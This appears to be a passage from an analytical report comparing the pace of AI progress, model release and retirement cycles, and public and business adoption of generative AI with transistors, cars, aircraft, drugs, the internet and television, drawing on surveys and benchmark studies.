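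METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is for minutes of human work, while the 24 months of Moore's law is for transistors. The two doublings are not equivalent, so these figures don't show that AI is improving nearly seven times as fast. The cost of a fixed level of performance is a better basis for comparison, because in both cases it measures how much less the same performance costs a year later.

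Suppose a certain number of transistors, a certain amount of DNA sequencing and the training of a certain AI model each cost $1,000 today. At the average rates in Farmer and Lafond's cost records, and at Ho and colleagues' central estimate for AI, the bills would fall as follows:

| What the money buys | Change per year | Time to halve | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months | $223 |
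| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months | $80 |
| Training to a fixed benchmark score | −83% | 4.6 months | $5 |

The last row holds the price of computation constant, so the cost would fall further if chips got cheaper. Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 would put the final cost between $1,000 and less than a cent.

The AI figure also covers only a few years, and older technologies had periods of rapid improvement too. Sequencing one human genome cost about $7 million in October 2007 and under $8,000 in October 2011, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost fell about 5.5-fold a year, close to the central estimate for AI. So AI is probably getting cheaper much faster than transistors did on average, but it isn't clear that its rate is unprecedented.

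Even this comparison is imperfect, because AI capability has no common unit. Nordhaus could measure light in lumens whether it came from a candle or a bulb, but AI researchers rely on benchmark scores, which reflect a mix of skills that changes with the choice of benchmarks.

The problem is worse for time horizons and index points, which leads some critics to object that charts of AI progress have no good y-axis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for a model. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

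On METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in 2023, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost two years later. Most of that growth was on the easy stretch. If horizons have since kept doubling at the same pace on the harder stretch, the underlying ability must have grown faster than before.

The charts are still useful despite this objection. A manager has some idea what a two-hour task is, whereas no one can say that about an index point. The doubling time also lets us compare AI progress from one year to another, but it can't be compared with the doubling time for chips or cars.

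### Exponential growth or a series of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a levelling-off fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, which gives most weight to the latest and longest horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

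Later results count against the single S-curve. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of about an hour and a half. If that was the curve's midpoint, the ceiling should be about twice as high, or three hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and the low end of its range was 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks between the two dates, but that change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by only 55%.

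In their other proposal, which is harder to dismiss, Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, the base model's and the reasoning added on top. Each follows its own S-curve. They show mathematically that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially until the first curve reaches its midpoint. After that, growth slows as each curve flattens, and stops once the last one has flattened. On this view, exponential progress continues only if a new breakthrough arrives before the gains from the previous one run out.

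Their fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then falls below it. In its update that November, METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can score. This favours METR's forecast, although four or five months is a short test. The general idea also fits other technologies, including DNA sequencing, whose long trends were made up of successive designs. AI's exponential growth so far could therefore be followed by a plateau or by another decade of growth, depending on whether researchers find something as useful as reasoning.

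### Success on real work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which work inside a company often lacks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the ECI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI.

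Naam's critics reply that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the estimate, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some tasks staff hand to AI may be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter most at high success rates. If one task in four were impossible, no model could reach 80%. But explaining a gap this large would take a great many impossible tasks, so Naam seems right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can reliably do at work.

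Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than predicted. But four months is a short period, and as the models improved, staff may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

Higher task success does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster. People still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

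### How forecasts have fared

Some recent forecasts of AI progress have turned out too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a frontier time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the wide margin of error made that figure hard to take literally.

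Expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research were also low. Mowshowitz recounts that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic.

AI 2027, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, set its forecast far too high for real work inside companies. By Naam's figures, it implied an 80% horizon 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's.

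## How often new AI models appear, compared with cars, aircraft, drugs and chips

AI companies are releasing new models more often, though they can deliver the same rise in ability in a few large releases or many small ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 14 new top models between January and early December 2026, about one every 24 days, compared with five in 2024.

### Which releases count

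These companies publish dozens of models a year, most of them small, cheap or specialised, so any count needs a rule. Here a release counts as a generation if it meets three conditions:

- It is a general-purpose language model with a new name or version number.
- Its maker presents it as its flagship or most capable model at the time.
- Any developer can use it, even if the maker still calls it a preview.

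The rule leaves out Google's cheaper Flash models, models built only for coding or speech, and revisions that kept an earlier model's name. It also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which only approved customers can use. The dates come from the companies' notices, such as OpenAI's *Changelog*, and from endoflife.date, a community-run site that records when software versions are released and retired. Google's list starts with its first Gemini model.

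| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude 1 (14 Mar), 1.3 (18 Apr), 2 (11 Jul), 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), 3.5 Sonnet (21 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (23 May) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
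| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |

The date for Gemini 1.5 Pro is its general release, about six weeks after a preview. Using the preview date would change the 2024 median by only four days.

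The next table gives the median time between a company's consecutive releases, counting each interval in the year it ended.

| Year | Number of intervals | Median interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3.6 months |
| 2024 | 5 | 4.0 months |
| 2025 | 13 | 2.9 months |
| 2026, to 5 December | 14 | 2.3 months |

With so few intervals, the difference between 2023 and 2024 means little. Without Claude 1.3, a minor revision, the 2023 median would be 4.4 months. The 2026 figure also depends on a judgement about which models to count. It excludes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, and its successor, Opus 5.5. Including them would cut the median to 1.7 months.

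Google releases top models less regularly than the other two. It went almost eight months without a new one in 2026, then released two within four weeks.

### Counting only large steps

One way to pick out the large steps is to count only changes in the whole version number, such as Claude 4 to Claude 5. That leaves nine intervals since 2023, with a median of 12.6 months. The longest was the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5.

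The companies tend to save whole numbers for models they consider much better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But they also choose the numbers for marketing, and ability can change a lot when the number changes only a little. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the measured time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, though the later figure is very uncertain. Counting only whole numbers also leaves out o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

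A generation can also be defined by a fixed amount of improvement, regardless of what the models are called. If a generation means a fourfold rise in time horizon, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies a new one about every seven months. So the interval between AI generations could reasonably be anything from two months to a year, depending on how much improvement a generation has to bring.

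### Older industries

| Product | Dates of successive versions | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI models, every new version | 2026 | 2.3 months |
| Top AI models, whole numbers only | 2023–2026 | 13 months |
| Apple's iPhone | Yearly since 2007 | 12 months |
| TSMC's most advanced chip processes | 2018, 2020, 2022, 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| Volkswagen Golf | 1974, 1983, 1991, 1997, 2003, 2008, 2012, 2019 | 6 years |
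| Boeing 737 family | 1968, 1984, 1998, 2017 | 16 years |

The dates for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, are when it began volume production at 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The dates for the 737 are when the original aircraft, the Classic, the Next Generation and the MAX each entered airline service.

New versions of top AI models, including decimal ones such as 4.5, come out about five times as often as new iPhones and 30 times as often as new generations of the Volkswagen Golf. Whole-number versions alone come out about as often as new iPhones and roughly twice as often as new chip processes. That is still much more often than new cars or airliners, but it isn't unusual for consumer electronics.

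Drugs don't fit in the table because a company rarely replaces a drug with a new version, so the usual measure is development time. In a 2016 study, economists led by Joseph DiMasi of Tufts University estimated that drugs take about eight years on average to go from the first human trial to approval. At the 2026 pace, an AI company would release about 41 top models in that time, or seven or eight counting only whole-number versions.

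Comparing other products' development times with the gaps between AI releases makes AI look faster than it is, because the two measure different things. A drug company with many drugs in trials can launch one every year even if each takes eight years to develop. AI companies also overlap their projects. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, about three times the typical gap between releases today.

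### How long a model stays in service

When a company retires a model, everyone using that model loses it on the same day. Requests to the old model either fail or go to a replacement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it may retire a preview with as little as two weeks' notice.

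| Model | Released | Retired or due to retire | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 |
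| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 | 2 |

These dates apply to developers who use the models through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). Companies can remove models from consumer apps sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its launch, though developers could still use it.

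The table may exaggerate how much lifespans have shortened, because any recent model that has already retired must have had a short life, while others from the same period, such as GPT-5.2, are still running. The evidence for Anthropic's models is stronger because endoflife.date lists a retirement date for every Opus and Sonnet model the company released in 2025, all 12 to 14 months after launch. Anthropic had released seven newer top models before Opus 4 retired.

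Cars and aircraft stay in use far longer than AI models. The research firm S&P Global Mobility put the average age of American cars and light trucks at 12.8 years in 2025, and the International Air Transport Association put the average age of airliners at 14.8 years at the end of 2024. These are the ages of vehicles still in use, whereas the AI figures are whole lifespans, so the actual gap is wider. If every car lasted equally long and the fleet stayed the same size, the average car would be halfway through its life. Drugs can last even longer, as with aspirin, which has been on sale since 1899.

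Many customers stop using an AI model long before it is retired. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* looked at paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. Almost all of that use moved to the newest model within two months. For comparison, half of eligible iPhones switched from iOS 17 to iOS 18 in about five weeks, but reaching 70% took about five months.

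OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, because the service is designed to make switching easy. The pattern was also less clear for Google. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained its most used model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 came out. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for a subscription. The rest mainly used weaker models, so a new top model doesn't reach everyone at once.

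Some users don't want the new model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back. In its notice of the final withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work and preferred the older model's conversational style. Once a model is retired, researchers also can't repeat their tests on it. They can do so only with models that people can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the makers can't take back the copies.

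### Why the intervals are short

A carmaker has to make new tools and rearrange an assembly line before it can build a redesigned car. An AI model is a large file, so once training ends, the company can copy it to its data centres without building anything new. The chips that run the models are the closest equivalent to a factory, and their supply is limited. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

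A company can also replace a model for all its users at once. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December 2026. Customers may still have to change their code. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list five ways code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can stop working with Sonnet 5.5.

Competition pushes companies to release models sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, in what 9to5Mac describes as a "code red" response to Gemini. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that both companies announced new models on 22 September 2026. But competition doesn't guarantee a release. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google's chief executive promised a major model for June 2026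 that never appeared, and that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems.

Developers can also release a new model without repeating pre-training, which is usually the most expensive stage. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and the result is called a base model. Developers can train the same base model further several times, using reinforcement learning and other methods, and release each improved version under a new number.

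### Software updates or new designs?

Several releases can share one base model, so critics can fairly object that many so-called generations are closer to software updates than to new designs. On that view, they should be compared with yearly changes to a car's trim and electronics, or with phone updates, and AI's lead over other industries would mostly disappear.

Knowing which releases have a new base model would help settle the matter, but companies seldom disclose this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is an exception, crediting the model partly to large investments in pre-training. Outsiders otherwise have to rely on clues, such as a change of tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model reads. A model learns to use those pieces during pre-training, so a new tokenizer suggests a new base. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, has a different tokenizer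 from Haiku 4.5. That doesn't prove it has a new base, because engineers can adapt an existing model to a new tokenizer.

Gemini 4 Carbon looks more like an update. It came out four weeks after Argon, with the same standard price and the same programming interface, so existing software keeps working when Google switches it to Carbon. But the matching interface is only weak evidence of that, since a company can put an entirely new model behind an old interface.

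Incremental improvements can matter to users, as new base models do. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements that nevertheless made coding agents reliable enough for daily work. For someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task, tests of what it can do are more useful than knowing how its maker trained it.

Older industries reuse designs too. All four generations of the 737 share a fuselage cross-section and a single type certificate (the regulator's approval of a design), first issued in 1967. If only completely new designs counted as generations, Boeing would have produced one generation of the 737 in almost 60 years, and the gap between AI and airliners would still be very large.

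Version numbers can also understate how often AI products change. OpenAI offers developers a model name, chat-latest, that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company replaced the model behind that name in August and October 2026. By contrast, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it did not change the model.

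## How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

In the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request. The internet took about eight years to reach the same share of Americans, counting from the start of commercial traffic in 1995. AI gained most of this lead in its first two years. Since then it has spread about as fast as television did at the same stage. Most users neither pay for AI nor use it every day.

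### A survey built for comparison

The 62% comes from the survey behind the St. Louis Fed study cited earlier for the start dates of computers and the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming designed the survey to match the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour market survey. In 1984 the government began asking, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The new survey includes a definition of generative AI, examples such as ChatGPT, and almost the same question about it. A second question covers use outside work, and anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user.

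The respondents belong to a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample. The researchers set quotas for age, sex, education and income, then weight the answers to match government figures. People who take online surveys may still be keener on technology than other people. As a check, the researchers compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, and the online survey found 29% later that year.

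In the first result, for August 2024, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after its start date, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three. The internet figure is less comparable than the computer figure because the government survey had no question on internet use until 2001. Earlier internet figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that estimates use from subscriber records and counts people of all ages.

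The 39% turned out to be too low. The survey had first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions. In August 2025 the researchers randomly chose some respondents to get the question about use first. In that group 88% had heard of generative AI, against 80% of the others. The St. Louis Fed appendix suggests that some people had guessed that a "no" would shorten the survey. Correcting for this raised the 2024 figures by five or six percentage points. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, give the current series:

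| Quarter | Working-age adults using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% |

In the original 2024 results, about 27% of workers used AI for their jobs, close to the 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984. The gap was much wider outside work, where the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers.

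Workers have now also taken up AI faster than they took up computers. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using it rose from a corrected 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Computers reached a similar share in about 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC came out, according to the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger.

### The first jump and the later climb

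Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI fitted a trend to adoption curves for technologies like these and found that the time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If the trend is extended to 2022, a new technology would reach 10% after eight years, 50% after 12 and 70% after 13. Generative AI passed 50% in about two and a half years.

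The trend is a rough guide because Epoch AI used only a few technologies, all of which reached 70%. The time to reach the first 10% had not fallen.

These comparisons mix two things, how quickly a technology gets started and how quickly it climbs afterwards. The slope of the logistic curve, r, isolates the climb. If use rises from a share a to a share b, and the ceiling is 100%, then

r = [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / years

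For generative AI, the first and last figures in the series give 0.48 and −0.22. The difference is 0.70 over 1.75 years, so r is about 0.40 a year. The next table compares this rate with those of older technologies over roughly the same part of the curve. The figures for older technologies come from the US Census Bureau, the ITU, Pew and the audience-research firm Nielsen.

| Technology | Who counts | Climb | Years | Slope per year |
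|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Households | 41% (1930) to 62% (1950) | 20 | 0.04 |
| Electricity | Households | 35% (1920) to 68% (1930) | 10 | 0.14 |
| Internet | People of all ages | 43% (2000) to 62% (2003) | 3 | 0.26 |
| Smartphone | Adults | 46% (2012) to 64% (2014) | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| Television | Households | 45% (1953) to 65% (1955) | 2 | 0.41 |
| Generative AI | Adults aged 18 to 64 | 45% (2024) to 62% (2026) | 1.75 | 0.40 |

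AI adoption is rising about one and a half times as fast as internet adoption did at the same level of use, but no faster than television adoption did. The telephone's rate is unusually low because many households gave up their phones in the Depression.

AI's early adoption was more unusual than its later growth. It reached 45% adoption less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the smartphone took about five years from the first iPhone, the internet five and television eight. AI was about three years ahead of the internet at 45% and about four and a half years ahead at 62%, so roughly 70% of the lead had built up by the time AI reached 45%.

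Extending the fitted curve for AI adoption back to the day ChatGPT came out implies that 29% of working-age Americans were already using generative AI. The real figure was close to zero, so use must have risen sharply at first and then more slowly.

GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity have spread more widely than most medicines, but less widely than AI. In polls by the health-research organisation KFF, the share of American adults taking one rose from 6% in May 2024 to 12% in November 2025, more than four years after US regulators approved Wegovy for weight loss. By then, 18% had tried one. The drugs have far fewer potential users than AI because patients need a prescription and often pay hundreds of dollars a month, and many people have no medical reason to take one.

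### When use might reach 80%

If AI use stays on the fitted curve, 80% of working-age Americans will use AI by about the third quarter of 2028. The logarithm in the formula is now 0.48 and equals 1.39 at 80%, so at 0.40 a year it will take about 2.3 years to get there. The curve fits the six quarters between the end points to within two percentage points.

The 100% ceiling is the weak part of the projection. A curve with an 80% ceiling fits the same survey figures only slightly worse, and would never quite reach 80%. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports that 83% of the non-users Pew surveyed gave lack of interest as a reason for not using AI, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

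The internet's later history also suggests that 2028 is too early. According to the St. Louis Fed figures, internet adoption rose from 20% in year two to 60% in year seven, a logistic slope of 0.36. At that pace it would have reached 90% in five more years, but it took about two decades. The last people to adopt the internet were presumably the hardest to persuade, and the same could be true of AI.

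### Testing the comparison

AI's early lead depends partly on the start date. Counting from GPT-3's release in June 2020 would put AI at 45% after four years, only about a year ahead of the internet, but GPT-3 was a tool for developers, not a mass-market product. Counting the computer from 1977, when three popular home machines including the Apple II came out, would widen AI's lead over it. Changing the start dates doesn't affect the slopes.

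Free access matters more. People could try ChatGPT at no cost on phones and networks they already had, but a home computer in 1984 was a large purchase. This probably explains why home use of AI in 2024 was so far ahead of home use of computers in 1984, while use at work, where employers usually pay, was roughly level.

A far smaller share of households pays for AI than paid for the internet at a similar age. Michigan Public (2026), citing the Bank of America Institute, reports that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. In December 1998, when the commercial internet was about the same age, the Census Bureau found that 26% of households had internet access at home, usually for a monthly fee. This comparison understates AI's uptake, though, because people who are happy with the free version have no reason to pay.

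Counting people rather than households makes AI's spread look slightly slower. If 40% of adults used AI, and couples took it up independently, 64% of two-adult households would contain a user. In practice couples influence each other, so the gap is smaller. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. In the working-age survey, 52% to 55% of individuals used it around then. The surveys cover different ages and ask different questions, but they suggest that counting households would raise AI's figure by only a few points.

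Browsing records offer a check that doesn't rely on people's memories. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracks visits to ChatGPT from home computers and finds similarly rapid growth. Its count is probably too low, because it misses phone apps and computers at work.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Estimates of the share of Americans who use AI range from a few per cent to well over half, depending mostly on what counts as use. The table compares the working-age survey with three polls from early 2026, conducted by Pew Research Center (*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026), Ipsos for Epoch AI (2026), and Edison Research (2026).

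| Definition of use | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI, ages 18 to 64 | Bick and colleagues, Q1 | 58% |
| Uses a chatbot weekly | Edison Research, February | 52% |
| Used an AI service in the past week | Ipsos, March | 51% |
| Uses chatbots at all | Pew Research Center, February | 49% |
| Uses chatbots daily | Pew Research Center, February | 24% |
| Used AI on six or seven days of the past week | Ipsos, March | 8% |

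Pew's 49% is nine points below the 58% partly because Pew includes people over 65. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) describes a poll in which 34% of that group had used AI in the past week. A little under a quarter of American adults are over 65, so including them at that rate would lower the 58% to about 52%. Pew also asks about chatbots, a narrower category than generative AI.

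The figures for daily use are further apart, at 24% for Pew and 8% for Ipsos. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in the past week. Someone who considers themselves a daily user may have skipped several days that week. In a second Epoch AI and Ipsos poll in the summer, 19% of respondents reported near-daily use.

More than doubling in about five months would be extraordinary, and other surveys don't show a rise that large. In polls covered by NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily use in personal life rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), from October, doesn't confirm or rule out such a rise, because its highest answer was changed to "5 or more days".

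Short-term trends in other polls look just as unreliable. Edison Research found that weekly use rose from 52% to 65% in the three months to May 2026, while the working-age survey showed a rise of only four points between the first and second quarters. In 2025, Epoch AI found almost no change in weekly use among registered voters between early summer and November. Pew's longer series is steadier. It shows the share of adults who have used ChatGPT rising from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), though Pew changed the question before the last survey.

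Most people who use AI use it lightly. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of users did only one or two quick tasks with AI on their busiest day of the week, and 6% relied on it heavily. Use at work is also light. The St. Louis Fed found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But when it looked at individual tasks, such as preparing research reports, it found fewer than 3% where at least half of the people doing the task used AI for it. Workers who had used AI for six months or more applied it to more of their tasks, so use may deepen with experience.

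The amount of text AI processes for each user seems to have grown much faster than the time people spend with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's volume of tokens rose 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this could mean up to 20 times as many tokens per user, partly because answers got longer. By contrast, ChatGPT app users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March.

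Estimates of how many people pay for AI also conflict. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a PNC Bank estimate that about 2% of American households pay for generative AI, up roughly 155% in a year. Bank of America's estimate was 3%, up only about 10%. Each bank's data cover only its own customers, which may explain some of the difference, but the growth rates are too far apart for either to be a reliable guide to the whole country.

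More people say they pay for AI than the bank records suggest. In the Ipsos poll, 4% of adults said they paid for ChatGPT themselves, 3% for Gemini and 5% for Microsoft's Copilot. The Copilot figure includes people who get it as part of Microsoft 365. Banks may not recognise payments for bundles, or payments made through an app store, as spending on AI.

### Firms

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Yet a separate survey of senior executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Both figures could be roughly right, because most firms are tiny. Suppose a town has nine shops with two workers each and a factory with 100. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the town's firms have adopted it, but the factory employs 85% of the town's workers.

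*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests several other causes of the gap, including differences in wording and in what respondents know. An executive may count a small trial that someone else would think too minor to mention, or may want the firm to look modern.

The wording of the Census Bureau's question had a large effect on its figures. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, then about use in any business function. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so figures from before and after the change don't form one trend. The old question put adoption at 5% to 7% of businesses when far more workers said they used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring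 AI Adoption among Firms* attributes that gap mainly to measurement. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

Employees also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, 36% of recent users had used AI for work, but only 18% said their employer gave them access to a chatbot. Half of those who used AI for work in the Ipsos poll did so with a personal subscription or no subscription.

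Ramp, a company that provides corporate payment cards, measures spending instead. Epoch AI adjusted Ramp's data for the mix of industries and estimated that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI by mid-2025. Ramp's customers may still be unusually early adopters. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2025 that 88% of survey respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. That figure includes organisations where only one team uses AI, and only about a third of respondents said their organisations had begun to expand it across the business.

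Future growth among firms may be slower. When the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, 22% expected to be using it within six months. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* puts the share of firms using AI at roughly 20% and reports that most non-adopters think AI doesn't apply to their work. These expectations could be wrong, since firms that have never tried AI may not know how they could use it.

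### ChatGPT's growth and differences between countries

ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch, faster than almost any other consumer app. Epoch AI names the game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads as likely exceptions. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. Between January 2024 and April 2025, paying users grew more slowly than total users, rising from 6 million to 20 million while the total grew about 4.5-fold.

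Growth slowed later in 2025, but the number of users kept rising. Between August and November, ChatGPT's monthly users rose by about 5% and Gemini's by about 30%. Growth was also shifting to countries where more people had yet to start using AI. Epoch AI reports that daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold in a year, leaving India with more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. India has over four times as many people, so the share of people using ChatGPT there was still only about half the US share.

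The United States trails some other countries in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, and 61% in Singapore, compared with 28% in the United States. The American figure is about half what Bick and colleagues' survey found for the same period, because Microsoft relies mainly on usage data from its own products. Its ranking of countries is probably more reliable than its percentages.

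American firms reported the highest AI adoption among the seven countries covered by Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which draws on a survey of senior executives from May to July 2026. Firms in Mexico and South Africa reported the lowest. The executives expected the gaps between countries to narrow, though on balance only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years. In most of the countries, firms predicted that their use of generative AI would fall.

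## What AI could reuse and what must still be built

Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT soon after it came out. OpenAI ran it in Microsoft's existing cloud data centres, and people reached it through phones, computers and broadband they already had. When OpenAI began selling subscriptions in 2023, it could take card payments and distribute its phone app through Apple's and Google's stores. Text also puts little load on a network. A 1,000-token answer is about 750 words, or five kilobytes, which a dial-up modem of the late 1990s could have delivered in about a second.

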